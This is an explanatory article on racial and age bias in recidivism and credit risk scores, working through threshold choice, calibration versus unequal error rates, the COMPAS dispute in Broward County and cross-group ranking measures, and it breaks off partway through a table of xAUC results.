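# Bias in recidivism and credit scoring: how thresholds and ranking errors harm groups defined by race and age

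## How a risk score becomes a decision

A risk score ranks people by their predicted chance of a bad outcome. In criminal justice that outcome is usually reoffending (recidivism), and in lending it is failure to repay a loan (default). Courts, prisons, probation departments and lenders in the United States use these scores, often with a cut-off that determines whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail, or whether an applicant gets a loan. The same cut-off can produce more mistakes against one racial or age group than against another, even when a given score corresponds to the same risk in both. A score can also misrank people by rating someone who will not have the bad outcome as riskier than someone who will.

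### From score to action

*What Is Risk Assessment*, a guide from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, illustrates a recidivism score with a fictitious tool. Staff record a few facts about a person, such as age at sentencing, time in juvenile custody, employment and family support. Each answer earns 0 to 2 points, with more points for younger people because they reoffend more often. The tool sorts the total into low (0–2), moderate (3–5) and high (6–8) risk. A total of 6 might correspond to a 60% risk, meaning that 60% of people with that total reoffended in the tool's validation study. The agency then supervises people in the high band closely and leaves someone with a total of 1 mostly alone.

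A credit score works in much the same way, except that a higher number means a safer borrower. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *What is a credit score?* defines it as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely a person is to repay a loan on time, which a formula calculates from their credit reports. Most scores lie between 300 and 850. Lenders use the score to set interest rates and credit limits, which can vary gradually with the score, and to approve or refuse applications, which requires a threshold.

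In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) write the yes/no case as a rule: a decision-maker takes the restrictive action if a person's score is at or above some number *t*, and otherwise does not. The number *t* is the decision threshold, and people who score at or above it are "flagged".

### Three different lines

In research on bias, "threshold" can refer to a risk score of 6, an age of 25 or an income of $50,000. Only the risk score is a decision threshold, because moving it changes what happens to people.

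The age of 25 is a group cut-off, which sorts people into groups for comparison. Moving it changes the gap an analyst measures but not the lender's decision on any applicant. The choice of age is largely convention. *findr* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, splits eight public lending datasets at 25 because earlier work did so, and the younger group makes up 2% of one dataset and 23% of another. US employment law protects people above 40, and *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) recommends that cut-off over arbitrary age brackets. The choice matters because a check at one age can miss discrimination at nearby ages. *Fair Forests* (2017) reports that a model trained to be fair only across the cut-off at 25 could still discriminate at ages such as 21–24 or 26–30, and that a model trained on age as a continuous number did better even at 25.

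The $50,000 income cutoff is a label threshold, which turns a measured quantity into the yes/no outcome the model predicts. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) varied this threshold between $6,000 and $70,000 on US census data and found that the model's accuracy and the measured gaps between groups both changed substantially. Recidivism models also depend on a choice of label, since "reoffends" may mean any new arrest or only an arrest for violence. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police arrest Black and white people who commit the same minor offences at different rates, so a model that predicts any arrest can overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. Practitioners often predict violent arrests instead, because researchers believe this problem affects them less.

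### One score, two groups

Suppose a recidivism score has three bands. Regardless of group, 20% of people in the low band reoffend, 40% in the middle band and 60% in the high band. Groups A and B have 1,000 members each, but are distributed differently across the bands.

| Band | Share who reoffend | Group A: people | Group A: reoffend | Group B: people | Group B: reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
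| Low | 20% | 200 | 40 | 500 | 100 |
| Middle | 40% | 300 | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| High | 60% | 500 | 300 | 200 | 120 |
| All | | 1,000 | 460 | 1,000 | 340 |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the bad outcome, is 46% in A and 34% in B. The score is calibrated, which means that people with the same score have the bad outcome at the same rate whatever their group. If 60% of high scorers in one group had the bad outcome and 45% in the other, a judge or lender would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*).

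If a court detains everyone in the high band, it flags 500 people in group A, of whom 300 would reoffend and 200 would not. In group B it flags 200 people, of whom 120 would reoffend and 80 would not. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the bad outcome, is 60% in both groups, so by that measure the court treats them alike.

The comparison changes when people are grouped by whether they would reoffend. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who do not have the bad outcome. The court detains 200 of the 540 members of group A who would not reoffend (37%) and 80 of the 660 in group B (12%). The false negative rate is the share not flagged among people who do have the bad outcome. The court misses 160 of A's 460 reoffenders (35%) and 220 of B's 340 (65%). A member of A who would not reoffend is therefore about three times as likely to be detained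 as one from B, and a reoffender from B is nearly twice as likely to be released as one from A.

Lending papers often count repayment as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative." If default is the positive outcome, as reoffending is in recidivism scoring, a false positive is a borrower who would have repaid but whom the lender refuses, and a false negative is a borrower who gets a loan and defaults.

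Lowering the decision threshold so that the court also detains the middle band gives these results:

| | A, high band only | B, high band only | A, middle and high | B, middle and high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 200 | 800 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 37% | 12% | 70% | 39% |
| False negative rate | 35% | 65% | 9% | 29% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 52.5% | 48% |

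The middle band is the same size in both groups, so the change flags 300 more people in each: 120 who would reoffend and 180 who would not. The false positive rate rises by 33 percentage points in A but only 27 in B, because A has fewer people who would not reoffend. Whether the disparity grew depends on the measure, since the gap widened from 25 points to 31 but the ratio fell from about three to one to less than two to one. The positive predictive values, which were equal before, now differ, although the score has not changed and is as well calibrated as it was. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) makes the general point that calibration concerns each score separately, whereas positive predictive value averages over everyone above the threshold, and the mix of scores there can differ between groups.

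### Why the error rates differ

Chouldechova also gives the equation that ties these measures together, with *p* for the base rate:

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

For group A at the higher threshold, the false positive rate is 0.46/0.54 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.65 = 37%. The first factor, which depends only on the group's base rate, is 0.85 for A and 0.52 for B. If both groups had the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, A's false positive rate would therefore still be about 1.65 times B's. Groups with different base rates cannot match on all three measures unless the prediction is perfect. The dispute over COMPAS, a recidivism score that ProPublica examined in Broward County, Florida, was largely about which of these measures should count.

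A different threshold would not remove the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues compare average scores, which do not depend on a threshold. In the example, the members of A who would not reoffend have an average predicted risk of 41%, against 30% for those in B. Among reoffenders, the averages are 51% and 41%. They prove that a calibrated score can equalise both pairs of averages only if the groups have the same base rate or the score predicts perfectly. They also prove that a score can come close to being calibrated and equalising both pairs only if it is close to one of those two cases.

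Researchers disagree about how much unequal error rates matter. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a single threshold holds everyone to the same standard, and that unequal error rates mostly reflect how risk is spread within each group. Almost any two groups would show some difference. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also rejects equal false positive rates as a test of fairness, but accepts different thresholds where the same error does more damage to members of one group. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the opposing intuition that harmless people in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to earn their higher scores. Both descriptions fit the example. Everyone in the high band has the same 60% risk, but a harmless member of A is still far more likely to be in that band than a harmless member of the other group, because the recorded facts about them resemble those of people who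 do reoffend.

Calibration also guarantees less than it seems to. Suppose the tool's designers ignored every difference among A's members and gave all 1,000 the group average, 46%. The score would remain calibrated, since 46% of them do reoffend. With a decision threshold of 40%, the court would detain the whole group, including the 540 who do not reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel liken this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit by neighbourhood. A bank that scored applicants only by zip code could produce perfectly calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy Black applicants.

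AUC detects this kind of failure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the bad outcome has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The three-band score has an AUC of 0.67 in group A and 0.68 in group B, and scoring everyone in group A at 46% would lower that group's AUC to 0.5. Although the two AUCs are nearly equal, the false positive rates are 37% in group A and 12% in group B. Cross-group AUC measures how well the score ranks reoffenders from group B above people from group A who do not reoffend, which the within-group AUCs do not show.

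### Where to put the threshold

In principle, the threshold follows from how bad each type of error is. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive it by comparing the expected value of the two actions at each level of risk. If correct decisions are given a value of zero, the threshold equals the harm of a false positive divided by the combined harm of a false positive and a false negative. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If releasing someone who reoffends is *k* times as bad as detaining someone who would not, the threshold is 1/(1 + *k*).

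In the example, detaining the middle band means jailing 360 people across both groups who would not reoffend to stop 240 who would. That makes sense only to someone who thinks a missed reoffender is at least 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful detention. For the low band, the ratio must be at least 4. Chouldechova cites estimates of this ratio from 2.6 to more than 15. At 2.6, the threshold is about 28%, and the court would detain the middle and high bands. At 15, the threshold is about 6%, and the court would detain everyone, so whoever chooses the ratio largely determines who is jailed.

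Agencies may choose a threshold based on their resources rather than on how harmful each kind of error is. The Bureau of Justice Assistance acknowledges that there is little empirical guidance on setting cut-offs and advises agencies to consider their resources, since a "high-risk" label is of little use if it covers more people than staff can supervise.

Lenders have a more natural threshold, the break-even point. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default loses $4,000, lending is profitable on average as long as the chance of default is below 20%. However, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) notes that nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender's estimate of its own mistakes is therefore lopsided, because its accounts include defaults but not wrongful refusals.

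### Who bears each error

A court that wrongly flags a defendant can harm them beyond the time they spend in jail. In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) estimated the effects of detention using the fact that some bail judges detain more readily than others and defendants do not choose their judge. They found that detention before trial made a conviction significantly more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty, and found suggestive evidence that it reduced formal employment afterwards. These estimates cover defendants whose detention depended on which judge they got. Some of them would have reoffended, so the estimates are only a rough guide to the harm of a false positive.

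The same study found that detention reduced crime and missed court dates before trial, so wrongly releasing people also does harm. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) measured that harm in Kentucky, where a programme automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. Hours in detention fell by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests before trial by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. By most valuations the reduction in detention outweighs the harm, but the result covers only low-level arrests and is weak evidence about releasing people in a high risk band. When a released person commits a violent crime, the victim usually knows the offender. Corbett-Davies and Goel infer that false negatives mostly hurt the defendant's own community, so a group with many wrongly detained members may also be the group most harmed by a more lenient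 threshold.

In lending, a false positive deprives the applicant of an opportunity. Delis, Fringuellotti and Ongena (2020), in *Credit and Income Inequality*, studied small-business owners who applied to a bank that granted loans by a credit-score cut-off. Five years later, acceptance had raised applicants' incomes by more than 10% relative to those of refused applicants, and most of the effect came from poorer people moving up the income distribution.

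A false negative costs the lender money and can hurt the borrower too. For student loans, the Missouri Department of Higher Education and Workforce Development's *Consequences of Default* lists collection costs, deductions from wages and up to seven years of damage to the borrower's credit score. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models credit scores as rising when borrowers repay and falling when they default. If repayment adds 50 points and default takes away 150, a loan raises a borrower's score on average when the chance of default is below 25%. If the lender's break-even point is 20%, applicants between 20% and 25% would gain on average from loans that lose the lender money. Above 25%, loans hurt borrowers on average as well. The model assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. Given what Delis and colleagues found about incomes,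 it probably understates what applicants lose when refused.

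## COMPAS in Broward County: one cut-off, different errors for Black and white defendants

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk tool that Northpointe, now called equivant, sells to courts and corrections agencies. Most defendants who enter jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire. The software turns their answers into several scores, including one for the risk of reoffending and one for the risk of violent reoffending. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

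The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that elsewhere, such scores inform decisions at every stage of a case, starting with bond amounts. Wisconsin judges consider COMPAS at sentencing, a practice that a defendant challenged in *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. Farič and Bratko (2025) point out in *Machine bias*, a re-analysis of the Broward data, that race is not an input to the score. Like other researchers, they describe the score as the product of 137 attributes. The vendor, equivant, rejects that figure in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that most of the 137 items record a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

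### ProPublica's test

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, concluded in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The article compared two defendants. COMPAS had rated a young Black woman high risk, and two years later she had no new charges. It had rated a white man low risk, and he was serving an eight-year prison sentence for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics worth thousands of dollars.

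ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes the much larger comparison behind the statistical case. Through a public records request, its reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial and matched them, by name and date of birth, to court and jail records up to April 2016. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 records.

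The reporters counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years of the score, the period Northpointe's guide specifies. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing court. According to the guide, supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones, so the reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a flag. After they dropped people whose records covered too short a period, 7,214 remained, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white. The other 1,064, including Hispanic defendants, are not included in the comparison below. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) is a separate study of COMPAS that focuses on Hispanic defendants.

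| | Black, score 1–4 | Black, score 5–10 | White, score 1–4 | White, score 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

These counts give the following rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
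| Positive predictive value | 63.0% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59.1% (505 of 854) |
| Correct overall | 63.8% | 67.0% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a score of 5 or more. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were 1.7 times as likely as Black defendants to have a score below 5.

ProPublica repeated the analysis with the violence score and arrests for violent crime, and found a similar gap. The false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 38% and 63%. The violence score also predicted poorly for both groups, and about four in five of the people it flagged were not arrested for a violent crime in the next two years.

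Black defendants in the data had more prior arrests on average, but much of the gap remains among people with similar records. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a score of 5 or more were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, number of priors and seriousness of the charge. The gap also appeared among people with few or no priors and among people facing only misdemeanour charges. COMPAS may use inputs that this adjustment leaves out, so the remaining gap could reflect those inputs rather than race itself. ProPublica's regression, in which age predicted a higher score even more strongly than race did, has the same limitation.

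### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe responded later in 2016 with *COMPAS Risk Scales*, a report by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, who argued that ProPublica had used the wrong test. COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well within each race, as measured by AUC, and about the same share of flagged Black and white defendants reoffended, as measured by positive predictive value.

ProPublica and Northpointe counted the same mistakes but divided them by different totals. COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants who were not arrested again. ProPublica divided those numbers by all defendants in each group who were not arrested again (1,795 Black and 1,488 white), which gives 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Northpointe divided them by all flagged defendants in each group (2,174 and 854), which gives 37% and 41%. Black defendants fare much worse by the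 first measure, and white defendants fare slightly worse by the second.

The first figure matters to a defendant who will not reoffend, because it is that person's chance of being wrongly flagged. The second matters to a judge, who sees the score but does not know who will reoffend. Low scores also look different from the judge's position. Among defendants COMPAS rated low, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants went on to reoffend. If the label misleads the judge at all, it makes Black defendants look slightly safer than they are, at least as measured by arrests.

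Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), two academic and policy researchers and an official of the US courts, made a similar case in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They say that they do not advocate for COMPAS, and that they oppose ProPublica's article because it could turn policymakers against risk tools in general, which they regard as better than unaided judgment. They re-ran the analysis on 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. The AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Rearrest rates in each band were also close:

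| Band | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 35% | 29% |
| Medium (5–7) | 56% | 53% |
| High (8–10) | 75% | 73% |

They then tested whether race helped to predict rearrest beyond the score, age and sex, and found no statistically significant effect. This is the standard test for bias in educational and psychological testing, where a test counts as biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups. By that standard, they found no evidence of bias in COMPAS. They add that a higher average score for one group is not a sign of bias if that group also has a higher rate of arrest.

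Some of their other objections to ProPublica are weaker. They point out that Northpointe developed the recidivism scale for people on probation and parole, while ProPublica tested it on people awaiting trial. This is a fair criticism of how Broward County uses the tool, but ProPublica tested it on the people the county was scoring, so the objection does little to weaken its findings about those defendants.

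Flores and colleagues also object that ProPublica forced a yes/no prediction on a tool that only estimates probabilities in three bands. But judges have to make a yes/no decision when they release or detain someone, and there is some evidence that the bands affect it. Barenstein (2019) writes in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that it is unclear how much judges rely on the score before trial, but cites a 2018 working paper by Cowgill that found a non-trivial effect at the boundaries between bands. Two defendants with nearly the same score can therefore be treated differently because they fall in different bands.

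### Moving the threshold from 5 to 8

Some critics thought that a threshold of 5 was too low and that only the high band should count as a flag. ProPublica had tried this and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to have a flag (16% against 5%). Flores and colleagues give the results for both thresholds in their smaller sample:

| | Black, 5 and over | White, 5 and over | Black, 8 and over | White, 8 and over |
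|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 1,829 | 696 | 845 | 223 |
| False positive rate | 42% | 22% | 14% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 59% | 75% | 73% |

Flores and colleagues describe this as a somewhat different pattern of results. Far fewer people are wrongly flagged, and the gap between the rates for Black and white defendants falls from 20 percentage points to 9. But the ratio between those rates rises from about 1.9 to 2.9. Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every possible threshold on the ten-point scale.

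The higher threshold also removes the flag from 1,457 people, of whom 806 had a new arrest and 651 did not. On these figures, someone who thinks a missed reoffender and a wrong flag are equally bad would narrowly prefer to keep the threshold at 5. Chouldechova considers a threshold of 8 hard to reconcile with estimates that a missed reoffender is at least 2.6 times as bad as a wrong flag. Those estimates would justify a threshold below 5, which would raise the false positive rate for Black defendants well above 45%.

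### Where the gap comes from

Chouldechova's equation follows from counting people. A group of *N* people with base rate *p* contains *pN* reoffenders, and the score flags a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each reoffender it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend, where PPV is the positive predictive value. The number of false positives is therefore *pN*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

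ProPublica's counts fit the equation exactly, as they must. The three factors below are those for the base rate, the positive predictive value and the false negative rate, in that order:

- Black defendants: (0.514/0.486) × (0.370/0.630) × 0.720 = 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: (0.394/0.606) × (0.409/0.591) × 0.523 = 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The false positive rate is 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and this ratio is the product of the ratios for the three factors. The base-rate factor is 1.63 times as high for Black defendants, and the share of reoffenders flagged by the score is 1.38 times as high. The factor for positive predictive value is 0.85 times as high, which narrows the gap slightly. If COMPAS had flagged the same share of Black reoffenders as white reoffenders, and its flags had been as reliable for Black defendants as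 for white defendants, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 38%. Where base rates differ as they do in Broward, analysts can therefore expect any score with equal predictive value to have unequal error rates.

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns three conditions: calibration, equal average scores among people who will not reoffend, and equal average scores among those who will. A short calculation shows why they conflict. Let *x* be the average predicted risk of people who will not reoffend and *y* that of people who will. If the score is calibrated, the predictions for a group add up to its number of reoffenders, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. Rearranging gives

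*x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

Now suppose that *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. With Broward's base rates, *x* would have to equal both 1.06 × (1 − *y*) and 0.65 × (1 − *y*). That is possible only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means that the score predicts perfectly. This is the theorem's first exception. The second is equal base rates, which make the two equations the same. The simplest score that then meets all three conditions gives everyone the group average, which is of little use to a judge. Broward is not close to either exception, because the groups' base rates are 12 points apart and COMPAS is wrong about a third of the time.

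The theorem applies to any risk scores, including a judge's intuitive estimates. It does not settle which condition a court should give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. They regard calibration as crucial, but think it may still matter that a calibrated tool violates the other two conditions.

### What equal error rates would cost

Chouldechova also calculated what it would take to make the false positive rates equal in Broward while keeping the positive predictive value for Black defendants at 59%, the level for white defendants. The false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70%. In ProPublica's data, this change would wrongly flag about 380 fewer Black defendants and miss about 760 more reoffenders.

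This trade-off is unfavorable, partly because requiring equal positive predictive value rules out better options. A court that accepts some difference in positive predictive value has a much wider choice of error rates, and Chouldechova thinks this may be the best approach in at least some cases. One way to do this is to set separate thresholds for Black and white defendants.

Whether the gap needs fixing depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Suppose that a court adds 12 months to the sentence of anyone who scores 5 or more. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average penalty would be about 2.6 months longer for Black defendants than for white defendants. Chouldechova's formula gives this figure by multiplying the 12 months by the difference in false positive rates. Among defendants who would reoffend, the difference in false negative rates produces a gap of about 2.4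 months. When Chouldechova applied similar hypothetical rules to the Broward defendants, using sentence ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines, Black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants, both among those who reoffended and among those who did not, except on the most serious charges, where there were too few cases to tell. If a high score brought help instead of punishment, a false positive would be someone who received support they did not need. Federal probation officers use a tool partly for that purpose.

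All of these calculations treat a new arrest as a new crime. US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, so some of the people in the "no new arrest" row probably did reoffend. Unequal policing may also account for part of the difference in base rates, which would make each group's error rates wrong by an unknown amount. Cowgill found, according to Barenstein, that longer detention at the bail stage affects whether people later reoffend, so high scores that kept defendants in jail may have contributed to some of the new arrests those scores predicted.

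### A mistake in ProPublica's data

The file ProPublica published is perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Barenstein, an economist, found a mistake in it. ProPublica's records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 could be followed for a full two years. ProPublica dropped those people if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. As a result, the file contains 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded, and everyone in it who was scored in the last nine months of 2014 is a reoffender.

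When Barenstein removed them, the base rate for all defendants fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. A separate calculation that uses the full data and allows for unequal follow-up gives about 34%, which suggests that the correction is about right. By race, the correction has these effects:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
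| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | about 27% | 48% | about 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Correcting ProPublica's mistake does not change its main finding. The false positive rates stay the same, because the mistake added only reoffenders and those rates cover only people who did not reoffend. The false negative rates hardly change, because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. (The corrected false negative rates by race are calculated here from Barenstein's other figures.)

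The measures that Northpointe relied on are more sensitive to the data error. Northpointe also missed the error, as did Flores and colleagues. In the corrected data, the two groups' positive predictive values differ by 6 percentage points instead of 4, and slightly more than half of the flagged white defendants were not arrested again. The ratio between the groups' base-rate factors also grows from 1.63 to 1.73, so the mathematical conflict is slightly larger than in the original data.

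The correction also changes the case for a threshold of 5. In the sample that Flores and colleagues used, 55% of defendants in the medium band reoffended. If the surplus reoffenders are spread evenly across the bands, the true figure is closer to 46%. Someone who thinks that missing a reoffender and wrongly flagging a defendant are equally bad would then prefer a threshold of 8, but would have preferred 5 on the uncorrected figure. Someone who thinks that missing a reoffender is 2.6 times as bad would still flag the medium band.

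### Other models make the same errors

To test whether a better-designed model would avoid the problem, Farič and Bratko trained several simple models on the Broward data to predict rearrest. They trained each model on 80% of the Black and white defendants and tested it on the remaining 20%, repeating this with ten different splits. The first model used six facts, including age, sex, prior crimes and juvenile record. The others added race, or used only age and prior crimes. They also collected results from earlier work, including an experiment by Dressel and Farid (2018) in which people with no legal training predicted rearrest from short descriptions.

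| | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white | False negative rate, Black | False negative rate, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six facts | 29% | 15% | 37% | 62% |
| Six facts and race | 31% | 15% | 35% | 61% |
| Age and prior crimes | 31% | 17% | 35% | 61% |
| Decision tree, age and prior crimes | 35% | 20% | 31% | 51% |
| Lay people, not told race | 37% | 27% | 29% | 40% |

Each method was right about 66% to 67% of the time, and each made the same kind of error as COMPAS. The models had lower false positive rates and higher false negative rates than COMPAS, as one would expect from a stricter threshold for flagging defendants. Adding race to the inputs made almost no difference. The human volunteers had the smallest gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, at 10 percentage points.

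Farič and Bratko conclude that critics may have wrongly vilified COMPAS, and that researchers should study why such different methods converge. They suggest that the likely cause is unequal arrests and sentencing, and the economic inequality behind them, but their experiment does not test that explanation. They trained all of their models on the same arrest records, so if police treated Black and white residents differently, every model would reflect the difference. They also used ProPublica's file without Barenstein's correction. The results are good evidence that replacing COMPAS with another model trained on the same data would not remove the gap, but much weaker evidence about whether the gap is fair.

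### What the scores did to confinement

None of this shows what judges did with the scores. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, a UCLA Law Review study, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compiled more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. They compared how often judges included confinement in the sentences of people COMPAS had scored and of similar people from the earlier period.

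Compared with similar people before, people with low scores were much less likely to go to jail or prison, and people with high scores were much more likely to go. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants because many defendants had low scores, but the difference between the two groups grew because Black defendants tended to have higher scores.

Using COMPAS could lower confinement for both groups and still create a gap between them, as an invented example shows. In ProPublica's data, 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants had low scores. Suppose that judges used to confine 40% of each group, and that after the county adopted COMPAS they confined 20% of people with low scores and 50% of everyone else. Confinement would fall to 38% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, a gap of 8 percentage points.

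Bahl and colleagues call the scores biased because they rest on historical data that reflects existing racial inequities. Flores and colleagues would presumably reply that the scores track real differences in rearrest. The sentencing records cannot show which view is right, because the rise in disparity would be the same either way. Bahl and colleagues' study also compares two periods, so its estimates depend on how well its model accounts for other changes in Broward's courts at about the same time. And it covers sentencing, whereas ProPublica's error rates are for people awaiting trial, so it does not show how many of the defendants jailed because of a high score would not have reoffended.

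## Misranking between Black and white defendants

The dispute over COMPAS was about a single threshold, usually a score of 5. But agencies and lenders often act on the whole range of a score. Under a common approach to corrections called risk-needs-responsivity, agencies match the level of services to each person's risk. Lenders raise interest rates as the predicted chance of default rises, and an agency with too few staff may start with the highest scores and work down. The organisation that builds a score may also not know where others will set the threshold. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, argue that in such cases a fairness check has to cover the entire range of scores, and cite COMPAS as an example. When people act on the ranking itself, someone who will not reoffend is harmed by being ranked as higher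 risk than people who will.

### Comparing people from different groups

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, extended AUC to pairs of people from different groups. The cross-group AUC, which they call xAUC, is the chance that a random reoffender from one group has a higher risk score than a random non-reoffender from the other:

xAUC(A, B) = Pr(score of a reoffender from A > score of a non-reoffender from B)

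To estimate it from data, an analyst pairs each of the *m* reoffenders in A with each of the *n* non-reoffenders in B and counts the share of pairs that the score ranks correctly:

xAUC(A, B) = [1 / (*m* × *n*)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[*Rᵢ* > *Rⱼ*]

Here *Rᵢ* is the score of reoffender *i* and *Rⱼ* is the score of non-reoffender *j*. The bracket counts as 1 if the reoffender's score is higher and 0 if not. Swapping the groups gives xAUC(B, A), and the difference between the two values is the cross-group gap. (Kallus and Zhou treat *not* reoffending as the positive outcome, so their formulas and results appear here in reverse.)

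Their formula gives no credit for ties. This hardly matters for a fine-grained score, but the three-band score in the earlier example produces many ties. Counting each as half, as before, gives the following results:

| Reoffender from | Non-reoffender from | Pairs | Reoffender higher | Same band | Reoffender lower | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 248,400 | 121,200 | 88,000 | 39,200 | 0.67 |
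| B | B | 224,400 | 117,600 | 71,200 | 35,600 | 0.68 |
| A | B | 303,600 | 222,000 | 61,600 | 20,000 | 0.83 |
| B | A | 183,600 | 60,000 | 61,600 | 62,000 | 0.49 |

The score ranks a reoffender from group A above a non-reoffender from group B 83% of the time, but it ranks a reoffender from group B above a non-reoffender from group A only 49% of the time, which is about as accurate as ranking the pair at random.

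Kallus and Zhou also draw this comparison as a curve. An ordinary ROC curve plots the share of reoffenders flagged against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. A cross-group ROC curve takes the false positive rate from one group and the share of reoffenders flagged from the other. In the example, when the court flags only the high band, it flags 65% of reoffenders from A and 12% of non-reoffenders from B. When it also flags the middle band, the shares rise to 91% and 39%. For reoffenders from B and non-reoffenders from A, the shares are 35% and 37% at the first threshold and 71% and 70% at the second. That curve runs almost exactly along the diagonal, as it would with random scoring.

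The AUC for the whole population is an average of the four values in the table, weighted by their shares of all pairs. In the example it is 0.69, higher than the AUC of either group. The increase comes from the pairs in which the reoffender is from A and the non-reoffender is from B. These are 32% of all pairs, and the score ranks them well partly because A's members generally have higher scores. A developer who reports only the overall AUC therefore gets credit for the difference between groups as well as for telling individuals apart.

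A "balanced" version of the measure compares people from one group with everyone in both groups who had the opposite outcome. This shows which group's members are misranked more often. In the example, the score ranks a non-reoffender from A below a random reoffender 59% of the time, compared with 77% for a non-reoffender from B. It ranks a reoffender from A above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time, compared with 60% for a reoffender from B.

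### The Broward results

Kallus and Zhou applied the measure to the Broward County data. COMPAS scores take only ten values, so they trained a logistic regression to get a finer ranking. This model estimates a probability from a weighted sum of facts about a person, such as age and prior arrests. They trained it on 70% of 6,167 defendants, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The table gives the chance that the model rated the reoffender as the riskier of the two people.

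| Pair compared | Ranked correctly | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Black reoffender, Black non-reoffender | 0.737 | 0.011 |
| White reoffender, white non-reoffender | 0.701 | 0.018 |
| Black reoffender, white non-reoffender | 0.813 | 0.018 |
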